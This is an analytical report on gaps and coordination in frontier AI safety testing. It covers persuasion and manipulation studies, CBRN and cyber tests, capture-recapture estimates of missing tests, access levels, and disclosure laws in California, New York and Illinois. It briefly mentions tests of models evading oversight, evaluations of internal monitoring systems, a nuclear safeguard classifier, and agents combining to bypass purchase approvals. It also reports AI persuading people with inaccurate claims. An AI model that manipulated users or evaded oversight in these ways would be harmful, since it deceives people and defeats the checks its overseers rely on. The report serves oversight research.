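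A conflict of interest is a reason to repeat even a test that the developer ran well. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and it said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked the serious cyber attacks they knew of. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI couldn't properly test that final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. A close copy of the original test would have been the right choice, because the question was whether the known attacks still worked. High correlation between tests is much less of a problem when testers are checking a repair than when they are searching for unknown dangers.

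thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, wants every lab to run every test that any lab runs. This would make models easier to compare, and each developer would gain tests with different blind spots from its own. The number of runs would grow quickly, though. If four labs each have 50 tests and one new model, they currently do 200 runs, and under this plan they would do 800. Some tests couldn't be shared at all, such as OpenAI's debugging tasks, which come from its own confidential research. There is also a risk that labs would stop inventing tests once they had a common set, and a danger missing from that set would then be missing everywhere.

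A second tester is also useful if the first loses access to a company's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so any refusal by OpenAI was brief. If OpenAI had refused for longer, Irregular could have continued to test its models for cyber risks, but only with OpenAI's permission.

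## Which risks does nobody appear to test, and is the gap real?

When several organizations test a model for cyber risk, one can lose access and the others can carry on. For some other risks, the maps show no tester at all. An empty cell can have at least five causes, and the documents rarely show which one applies:

| Why the cell is empty | Example | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ran a test | A little-known developer releases a model that no one examines for bias | Ask the developer and the likely outside testers |
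| Someone ran a test but didn't publish it | UK AISI shared most of its early results only with government and AI companies | Ask the testers, or wait |
| Someone published a test but the mapmaker missed it | The paper is in Chinese and the mapmaker searched in English | Search again, in other languages and places |
| The list of domains has no place for it | A coder files a nuclear test under CBRN | Go back to the documents and regroup the results |
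| Nobody can measure the harm on a model alone | Translators lose work | Study how people use the model |

A funder who pays for a test closes a gap only if nobody has already run that test. If AISI has run it in private, a second one may still be worthwhile as a check. If the harm depends on how people use the model, another test of the model by itself will miss it. A cell can be empty for several of these reasons at once.

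### Manipulation

Few developers appear to test for manipulation. Only three of 12 company frameworks name it, and only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Index clearly reported testing for it. But researchers, mainly from Oxford and UK AISI, have tested how well AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

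In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it:

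| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well placed to win. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

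The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more.

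Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This is the most worrying result for anyone concerned about manipulation, because a persuader who doesn't care about the truth can produce claims faster than one who checks them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from the ratio of these two effects, which is uncertain because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is much more certain.

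Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

The study used GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, among others, while the Institute's table lists GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1. The study would therefore fill the empty cells for OpenAI and xAI if the map had one row per company, but not if it had one row per model version.

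Persuasion also differs from manipulation. You can persuade someone with good evidence, but most people would call it manipulation only if you deceived or pressured them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) addresses this by measuring both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how well they work. It extends Google's published tests for Gemini 3 Pro with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

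Academics have tested some of the Chinese models too. *CogManip* (2026) scored 13 models on manipulative behavior over several turns of conversation. Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores. The Institute's table has empty rows for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

So the manipulation column is empty mostly because developers don't report on it, rather than because nobody tests for it. A narrower gap may remain in testing long-term use. Hackenburg and colleagues studied text conversations between strangers that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, so their study can't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every evening for a year.

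### Two maps of other material

Two projects have looked for gaps in other kinds of material, and both are easy to mistake for counts of tests.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, started from the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies to consider when assessing risk. The researchers had a language model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks according to which of these 22 items each question tests:

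| Item in the Code | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
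| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The researchers compared the model's labels with experts' labels for 597 questions and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies). Some labels still look wrong. For example, the model labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard, expert-written questions, as testing whether an AI tends to use its abilities harmfully.

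The paper also groups the items into four broad risks, and the coverage figures depend heavily on these categories. It gives "harmful manipulation" coverage of 88.2% because it counts questions about hallucination and bias as evidence about manipulation. Questions labeled as testing manipulation, persuasion or deception make up 0.3%. The 88.2% is also a little too high because it counts labels rather than questions, and some questions have more than one label. The BBQ benchmark, for example, has 58,492 questions but contributes 59,818 labels to this figure.

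The zeros are real for these six benchmarks, but they don't show that nobody runs such tests. Four of the nine companies in the Institute's Index reported testing for automated AI research, and Apollo and UK AISI both test whether models evade oversight. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out specialized and confidential tests by organizations like METR and Apollo. They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic use biology tests from SecureBio, but didn't include these among the six. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 322 SecureBio questions, compared with 17 CBRN questions in the whole collection.

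A count of questions also can't show who ran them. A benchmark adds the same number of questions to the count whether ten companies run it or none does. The study does support a narrower conclusion, which it emphasizes, that a developer can't show it has met the Code by publishing scores on popular benchmarks.

The other map covers laws, standards and similar documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive run by CSET. They chose the model after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They found the least coverage of three risks: AI welfare and rights (whether people might wrong an AI system), risks from many agents interacting, and the economic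 and cultural devaluation of human effort.

Six documents are weak evidence that the labels on 950 are accurate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplied "governance failure", so that risk's place among the most covered is not evidence of actual coverage. The Initiative also found that the model tends to label risks as covered when they are not. This makes the low scores somewhat more believable, because the error inflates scores. The archive has since grown to about 1,000 documents, but most are from the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

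This map doesn't count tests either. A bill that mentions a risk but never passes doesn't require anyone to test for it, and testers can work on risks that no law mentions. The map can suggest where a tester is unlikely to face a legal demand for results.

### Interactions among many agents

Both maps contain little on harm from AI agents acting on one another. The Institute's Index has no column for it, and Bengio and colleagues list no such risk in any of the 12 company frameworks.

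Harm that arises from interactions between agents is hard to measure by testing one model. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. For example, a company might have one agent that approves any purchase under £1,000 and another that splits large orders to get them through faster. Each would pass a test on its own, but together they could spend £50,000 without a human seeing the order.

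There are also too many combinations of models to test them all. Ten models make 55 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, if the same model can appear more than once. Each group could behave differently depending on the task and on what the agents are allowed to do.

Some tests do involve many agents, but someone classifying tests by risk would probably put them in another category. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, the model could run up to 64 helper agents. Most maps count this as a cyber test. It shows how much damage a team of agents can do on purpose, but not whether agents that serve different owners would harm people by accident.

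Governments and researchers have begun to describe what such testing should involve. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for testing and deploying agents, but listing a principle doesn't show that anyone has tested for it. Of the possible gaps considered here, interactions between different organizations' agents look most like a real one. Closing it would require testers to study whole systems instead of single models.

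### Models that stay inside the company

A map of released models leaves out models that a company uses only internally, so even a complete set of tests on such a model could be missing from the map.

Anthropic publishes system cards only with new releases, and its Risk Reports are due every three to six months. On that schedule alone, a model could be used internally for almost half a year before the next report. METR's exercise in early 2026 covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so there has been some testing in this area at those four companies.

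For the other five companies in the Index, nothing comparable has turned up. They may not have tested their internal models, or they may have tested them and told no one. Some may have no internal model much stronger than their public one, which would leave less to test. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what models exist. This makes the gap worse than an ordinary empty cell, where outsiders at least know what the missing test would cover.

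### Nuclear and radiological risks

Six of the 12 frameworks name all four parts of CBRN, but the tests developers describe are overwhelmingly biological. Secrecy explains at least part of this. Anthropic says nuclear information is too sensitive for a private company to test for these risks easily on its own, so it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests in November 2024, when an NNSA official said the agency's expertise suited it to evaluating both nuclear and radiological risks.

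The partners have been more open about a safeguard they built. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts dangerous conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. Anthropic then ran hundreds of invented prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels.

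That is a published nuclear test, but it measures the filter, not Claude's knowledge of how to build a weapon or its ability to help someone who got past the filter. If a coder gave Anthropic a full score under "nuclear" for it, the map would overstate what the public knows.

The cell for Anthropic and nuclear weapons is empty mainly because the results are secret. Other companies may have similar arrangements or none. The evidence is even thinner for radiological weapons, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Building one takes far less expertise than building a nuclear weapon, so a test of nuclear knowledge could easily miss this risk.

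### Surveillance

Surveillance is not among the risks the 12 frameworks cover, the Index's five domains or the Code's 22 items, so these lists can't show whether anyone tests for it.

The nearest common heading to surveillance is privacy, but privacy tests of language models often check whether a model reveals personal data that it should withhold. The concern with surveillance is that a model lets someone watch people on a much larger scale. A police force with millions of messages and too few officers to read them could use a model to read them all, even if the model never leaked anything it had memorized.

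A tester could measure parts of this, for example by removing the names from 1,000 social media accounts whose owners had agreed to take part and asking a model to work out where each owner lives. If such a study exists, it is probably classified under privacy, so it would be worth rereading the privacy papers before calling this a gap.

The rest of the harm depends on who has the cameras, the phone records and the legal power to use them. The paper *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an argument that red teaming can't properly assess harms that arise once people deploy AI in "societal, human settings". Surveillance fits that description, because two governments could use the same model, with the same test scores, and only one might use it to track journalists.

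### Obscure models and less-tested languages

Outside evaluators favor well-known models, as the data on social harms showed, so some of the blanks for little-known developers probably reflect a real lack of testing. But people who compile these maps also tend to look where it is easiest to search. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, relied on English-language searches. It didn't record the language of its sources or where the incidents happened, so its data can't be used to measure how much it missed. A map of tests compiled the same way would have the same weakness.

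Existing tests already cover several apparent gaps. *CogManip* includes models from four Chinese companies. The international network's second joint exercise and UK AISI's test of whether AI systems admit to being AI both covered several languages. But a study that includes a country doesn't necessarily cover the languages spoken there. A study with participants in India may have been entirely in English, and would then be little help to someone who uses a chatbot in Tamil.

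Even where multilingual tests exist, each usually covers one kind of risk. Finding out whether a model refuses to help with a weapon when asked in Amharic would require a test of that risk in that language. With 6 risks and 100 languages, there are 600 combinations for every model, and most of them are surely untested. It would take less work to run a short refusal test in many languages and follow up where the model does much worse than in English.

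### Estimating what two lists missed

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of tests to estimate how many tests are missing from both. The method comes from counting wild animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease went unrecorded.

Suppose system cards list 40 tests, evaluators' websites list 30, and 24 tests appear on both. The websites therefore include 24 of the 40 tests from the system cards, or 60%. If they include the same share of all tests, then their 30 tests are 60% of the total:

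total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different tests, so both lists missed about four. With small numbers it is safer to use a corrected version, called Chapman's formula, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applied to disease reports:

total = (41 × 31) ÷ 25 − 1 = 49.8

The assumptions matter much more here than the correction, which has little effect. According to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), the simple version requires a fixed set of items to count, an equal chance of each item appearing on a given list, independent lists, and no errors in matching items between lists. Matching is difficult when a system card and a website describe the same test in different words. If the mapmaker missed 4 of the 24 matches, the estimate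 would rise from 50 to 60.

The biggest problem is that the two lists are often not independent, because a developer often controls both. It writes the system card, and it may have to approve what the evaluator publishes. Tests with reassuring results are then likely to appear on both lists, and tests with embarrassing results on neither. Suppose there were 100 tests. Independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about 12 of them (40 × 30 ÷ 100). If the developer's influence raised that to 24, the formula would give a total of 50 (40 × 30 ÷ 24), half the true number.

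Disease researchers have the same trouble. In the Belgian case records studied in *Legionnaires’ disease*, the microbiologists behind one list were also legally required to report cases to the other. The study warned that this would make the estimate of total cases too low and the records look more complete than they were. The error can also go the other way. If evaluators used their websites mainly for tests that system cards had left out, there would be few matches and the estimate would be too high.

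*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, so that researchers can check whether two of them depend on each other. For AI testing, government institutes' publications are the natural third list, though developers influence some of those as well.

The formula estimates how many publishable tests the lists missed. It can't count tests that had no chance of appearing on any public list, however many lists are compared. If governments had run another 20 classified tests on top of the 50, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and so would the estimate.

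The method is also least reliable for the risks where people most suspect a gap. If system cards listed two manipulation tests and evaluators' websites listed one different test, the lists would not overlap and the simple formula would divide by zero. Chapman's formula would give 3 × 2 ÷ 1 − 1 = 5, but an estimate based on three tests deserves little weight.

### Can a gap be justified?

Some cells should stay empty. Testing takes money and scarce experts, and it would be a waste to test a small translation model for its knowledge of nuclear weapons. Other risks may be real but easier to handle without testing models. For example, a power company's meter measures a data center's electricity use better than any model test could.

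OpenAI has made both kinds of argument. Its first framework tracked persuasion and all four parts of CBRN. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with a narrower set of three categories, dropping persuasion, nuclear threats, and radiological threats. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, to count, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release.

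OpenAI gave reasons, so others can check them against evidence. The persuasion study supports OpenAI's case in one way, because most of the effect on opinion faded within months. But a campaign that reached voters the week before an election would care little about their opinions ten months later. Monitoring doesn't remove the need for tests either. OpenAI needs to know how persuasive a model is to decide how closely to watch its users, and it can't learn that from the violations it catches.

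The requirement that a danger be measurable is harder to defend, though it makes sense for a company to avoid setting thresholds it can't apply. If nobody tracks a risk until a good test exists, companies have less reason to develop the test, and the cell could stay empty indefinitely. Risks from interactions among many agents are an obvious candidate.

"The risk is unlikely" needs evidence as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even with practical countermeasures, every one of the 24 stayed above 5%. These numbers are probably too high to take literally. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would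 be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%.

The risks surely overlap, and $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. Still, the survey makes it hard for a developer to justify leaving out one of these risks by saying everyone knows it is remote.

A developer might also say that it looked and found nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists what it would have to publish for anyone to judge that claim, including how it searched, how many independent attempts it made, and how small a problem the test could have detected. The number of attempts can be misleading. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts ten times each. That makes 1,000 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.5, the test is worth only about

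1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182

independent answers. A developer that stopped testing for a risk after a result like this might still be right to do so, but it should report the 182 along with the 1,000.

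## What data would show whether coordination works?

Suppose UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed to divide the testing of next year's models, and a year later a coverage matrix had fewer empty cells. That wouldn't prove that the agreement had helped, because testers might have filled the same cells without it.

The amount of overlap can't settle the question either. The two institutes tested GPT-5 for the same three kinds of risk, which could have been a planned check or a failure to compare notes. Low overlap can come about by luck. If two organizations each choose two of eight domains at random, without a word to each other, the probability that they share none is

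(6 × 5) ÷ (8 × 7) = 0.54, or 54%.

More often than not, then, the matrix would look like a neat division of labor when nobody had divided anything.

### A plan, a record, a comparison and an outcome

To judge an agreement, a researcher would need all four of these:

- a plan, written before the tests, for who will test what and which tests someone should repeat
- a record of the tests that people then carried out
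- a comparison that helps to estimate what would have happened without the plan
- an outcome, chosen in advance, that the plan was meant to improve

The plan must be dated before the tests, because anyone can call an accidental repeat a replication afterwards. Even when organizations follow the plan, that doesn't show that coordination changed what they tested. If SecureBio agrees to test biology and Irregular agrees to test cyber, both will probably do so, since they already test those areas.

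People could also disagree about the outcome. These are some candidates:

| Outcome | Sign of success | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty cells | Fewer important risks without a test | Quick tests that fill a cell and find little |
| Unplanned repeats | Fewer near-copies that nobody asked for | Relabeling an accident as a check |
| Staff hours | The same coverage for less work | Cuts to tests that needed the time |
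| Timing | Outside results arrive before the release decision | Rushed work |
| Findings | Outsiders find serious problems that the developer missed | Some models have fewer problems to find |

Serious findings are the measure closest to the purpose of testing, but they are rare, so a year of data might contain only two or three. Empty cells in the map are much easier to count. Tracking several outcomes at once would be sensible, because an agreement can improve one by making another worse. For example, dropping an independent check of a developer's bioweapons tests would save hours and reduce overlap, but most people would call it a failure.

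### What each record should contain

A coverage matrix records that an organization reported a test, and how fully. Judging coordination takes more detail than that, and some of it is seldom public:

| Field | Is it public today? |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Usually, though a system card may rely on tests of an earlier model |
| Risk domain | Usually, under headings as broad as CBRN |
| Tester | Often, though OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra leaves four firms unnamed |
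| Dates of testing | Sometimes |
| Access to the model | Sometimes (in 7 of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read) |
| Method | In outline, often without the settings |
| Funder | Seldom for a particular test |
| Staff hours | Almost never |
| Result, or the reason for withholding it | Results often, reasons seldom |
| Plan that the test served | Almost never |

In a record of UK AISI's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra, most of the fields would be easy to fill, including the dates, the state of the safeguards and the result. The record would also need to include how many hours the work took and whether AISI knew, when it chose the test, that Irregular was testing the same model for the same risk.

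In the "plan" field, a tester could enter one of four short labels: "first test of this risk", "planned repeat of OpenAI's test", "check of a repair" or "no plan". A researcher could then tell deliberate replication from coincidental duplication, which no matrix in use today allows.

The field for withheld results would help separate tests that were run but not reported from tests that were never run. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list four degrees of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. A statement that the review took place would be enough to fill a cell. If the US nuclear agency had tested Claude's knowledge of weapons and entered "tested, result classified", a funder would not pay for the same test believing that nobody had run it.

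### Describing access

"Access" is the hardest field to fill in consistently, because testers describe it in their own words. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that evaluators and companies could both use:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
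| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: the tester sends prompts and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the tester can examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

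The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define what that means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes". The researchers believe their three levels correspond to these, and they expect the standards to change.

A reader would learn more from an access level than from "external experts tested the model", but still wouldn't know the state of the model's safeguards, which matters a great deal. Black-box access can include a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so the record should describe the safeguards separately.

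Time also needs its own entry. The proposal treats it as a third aspect of access, ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single level would poorly describe a tester who has deep access for three days or shallow access for a month. The levels work best as a summary beside separate entries for model access, information and time.

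METR's work inside Anthropic doesn't fit the scale, because METR was examining the company's monitoring systems. For that kind of test, the field would have to list the systems the evaluators could see.

### An invented comparison

Imagine that a group of institutes and evaluators agrees to coordinate its testing of eight models, while eight other models stay outside the agreement. The map has five domains, so each group has 40 cells. After a year the results are:

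| | Inside the agreement | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty cells at the start | 12 | 12 |
| Empty cells after a year | 6 | 9 |
| Cells filled | 6 | 3 |

The members could truthfully announce that they had halved the number of gaps. But testers also filled three cells for the models outside, so some of the progress inside would probably have happened anyway. Assuming the agreement did nothing for the outside models, it can take credit for at most

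(12 − 6) − (12 − 9) = 3

of the six filled cells. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other.

Attributing even the three extra cells to the agreement assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, and they may well not be. Developers who join an agreement are likely to be those who already welcome outside testers. Their models may also be better known, and outside evaluators favor well-known models. In either case, some of those cells would have been filled without an agreement.

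The agreement could also have drawn testers away from the models outside it. Suppose two of the outside cells stayed empty because the people who would have filled them were busy testing models inside the agreement. Without the agreement, testers would have filled five cells outside instead of three and, if the groups were alike, five inside as well. The agreement would then have added one cell inside and lost two outside, but the subtraction would still give three.

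With numbers this small, the result could also be due to chance. Testers filled nine of the 24 cells that were empty at the start. If they had filled nine at random, six or more would have been covered by the agreement about 20% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater, because one evaluator with a new test can fill the same column for several models in a week. Chance would be a poor explanation if there were ten times as many cells in the same proportions, but there aren't yet enough frontier models for that.

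If an agreement can't cover every model at once, its members could make a fairer comparison by drawing lots to decide which models it covers first. The models still waiting would serve as the comparison group. This would cost almost nothing. A model that already looked dangerous should be exempt from the draw, and the researchers would leave it out of the comparison.

Nobody can run this comparison fairly on the 2024 agreement between the UK and the US, because the institutes chose prominent models to test together, such as OpenAI's o1 and Kimi K3. Those models would have attracted more testers than most even without the agreement.

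### What Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards collect

Some of the infrastructure for such a record already exists. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, runs two projects. Every Eval Ever is a common format for test results and a public repository of them. Evaluation Cards combines those results with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and displays them on a website. At its release in 2026, Evaluation Cards covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

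One source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". The projects' software maps such names to a single identity so that the model isn't counted twice. It also keeps developers' results separate from outsiders', even when both have reported the same benchmark for the same model.

The Coalition doesn't estimate missing values, so a cell stays empty where a developer hasn't published a score. This is the right policy for counting gaps. The Coalition also writes that silence about a safety benchmark "is itself information", but this needs some care because someone may have run a test without publishing it, as with the nuclear tests at Anthropic.

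*Evaluation Cards* found results from more than one party for only about 900 (1.8%) of nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are surely due to chance or to different settings, since the threshold ignores both the size of the test and its random variation. Still, the differences suggest that a second result is often worth having.

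The project is less useful for dangerous-capability tests. It can take in results from Inspect, the testing software AISI built, so a score on a public set of hacking challenges would fit easily. A human uplift trial or a week of expert probing would not, because neither produces a score on a named benchmark. Classified results can't appear. The project's headline figures don't separate dangerous-capability tests from tests of mathematics or coding, so they can't show how much of this work the collection has captured.

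AISI has found that giving an agent more computing power changes which cyber tasks it can solve, so a reader needs to know the limits on each run. Every agent benchmark result in the collection lacked both those limits and the evaluation plan. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%.

The closest field to a "plan" is a link to a preregistration, a public statement, made before testing, of what a tester intends to do. The link was blank for all 635 benchmarks. To support a comparison like the one above, the collection would also need fields for funding and staff hours, and codes for the access levels.

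### What the law will add

Since companies seldom volunteer these details, a mapmaker might hope that the law will extract them. Three American states now require the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for incident reports, 2028 for audits |
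| Public account of outside evaluators' part | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least their role in the developer's framework |
| Summaries to officials of risk from internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Not among the main duties | Every three months, to the state emergency agency |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California's law is the most relevant today because it is the only one of the three already in effect. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

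A coder could use the report California requires to record the model, a summary of the result and some information about the testers. The law doesn't require companies to name the testers or to disclose the dates of the tests, the testers' access, who paid them or how long they worked. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Two companies can therefore comply with reports that no coder could compare.

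The law requires some of the information needed for the withheld-results field. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This helps only when the published document shows that something was removed, because a developer that never mentions a test has no removal to explain.

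Many risks also fall outside the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a CBRN weapon, evades control, or carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Bias, privacy and most manipulation don't count. The wording on cyberattacks also seems to exclude a model that only helps a human hacker, the case that AISI's Zero Energy test left unresolved.

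The secrecy about unreleased systems has a partial exception for models that stay inside a company. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a similar duty in Illinois. Officials will therefore learn about work that appears on no public map. California's law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and limits them to staff who need to see them.

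According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, auditors in Illinois will have to report on a developer's compliance, its internal controls, how they carried out the audit, and any conflicts of interest. This is different from mapping which risks the developer tests for, and a company could pass with a narrow framework as long as it followed it. The audits could still improve the record, because an auditor might find that a promised test was late or never happened. Anthropic found lapses of that kind in its own review of 2024, and outsiders couldn't have seen them.

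New York may offer the easiest route to better data. Its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could ask who tested a model, when and with what access, without a new law. The office is also due to publish annual reports, according to MLex's *New York governor signs AI transparency legislation into law* (2025), and those could include testing totals if the office chose to collect them.

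In Europe, most of the information goes to officials. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require developers to report directly to regulators, whereas California's reports are public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Developers that sign the Code of Practice also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The EU AI Office could end up with the best record of outside testing, though the public might see little of it.

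All of these duties fall on developers. The state laws don't require METR, a university or UK AISI to report a test, so an outside study of an open-weight model could be missing from the official record. A developer's account of outside testing also gives only the developer's version. California bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage fabrication, but an honest summary can still omit the test that would be most useful for mapping who tests what.

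### Are governments ready to share records?

Suppose every tester did keep a full record. Countries would then need ways to exchange them, and many don't have any. The World Internet Conference review by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, published in November 2026, counts how many of 24 countries have "relatively stable arrangements" for various parts of AI governance. These are the ones that bear most directly on coordinated testing:

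| Arrangement | Countries, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Taking part in international bodies, common standards and shared evaluation protocols | 14 |
| Red teaming, system-level tests and safety audits | 9 at most |
| Cross-border warnings, shared cases and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |

More countries belong to international bodies than have routine ways to report incidents to one another. Judging coordination by its outcomes depends on such reports. If evaluators in one country miss a dangerous behavior and it causes an accident in another, no one can count the miss until the first country hears about the accident. Reports of near misses would be even more useful, since near misses are more common and hurt no one.

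The scores deserve some caution. The first row counts signing joint statements and hosting conferences as well as joint evaluations, so 14 probably overstates how many countries share test methods. A single EU regulation can count as evidence for France, Germany and Italy separately. The researchers assessed public information up to the end of August 2026, and they warn that a country may have arrangements they didn't find. They also chose the 24 countries partly because public information was available. Countries outside the sample may well have less in place, but the review can't establish that.

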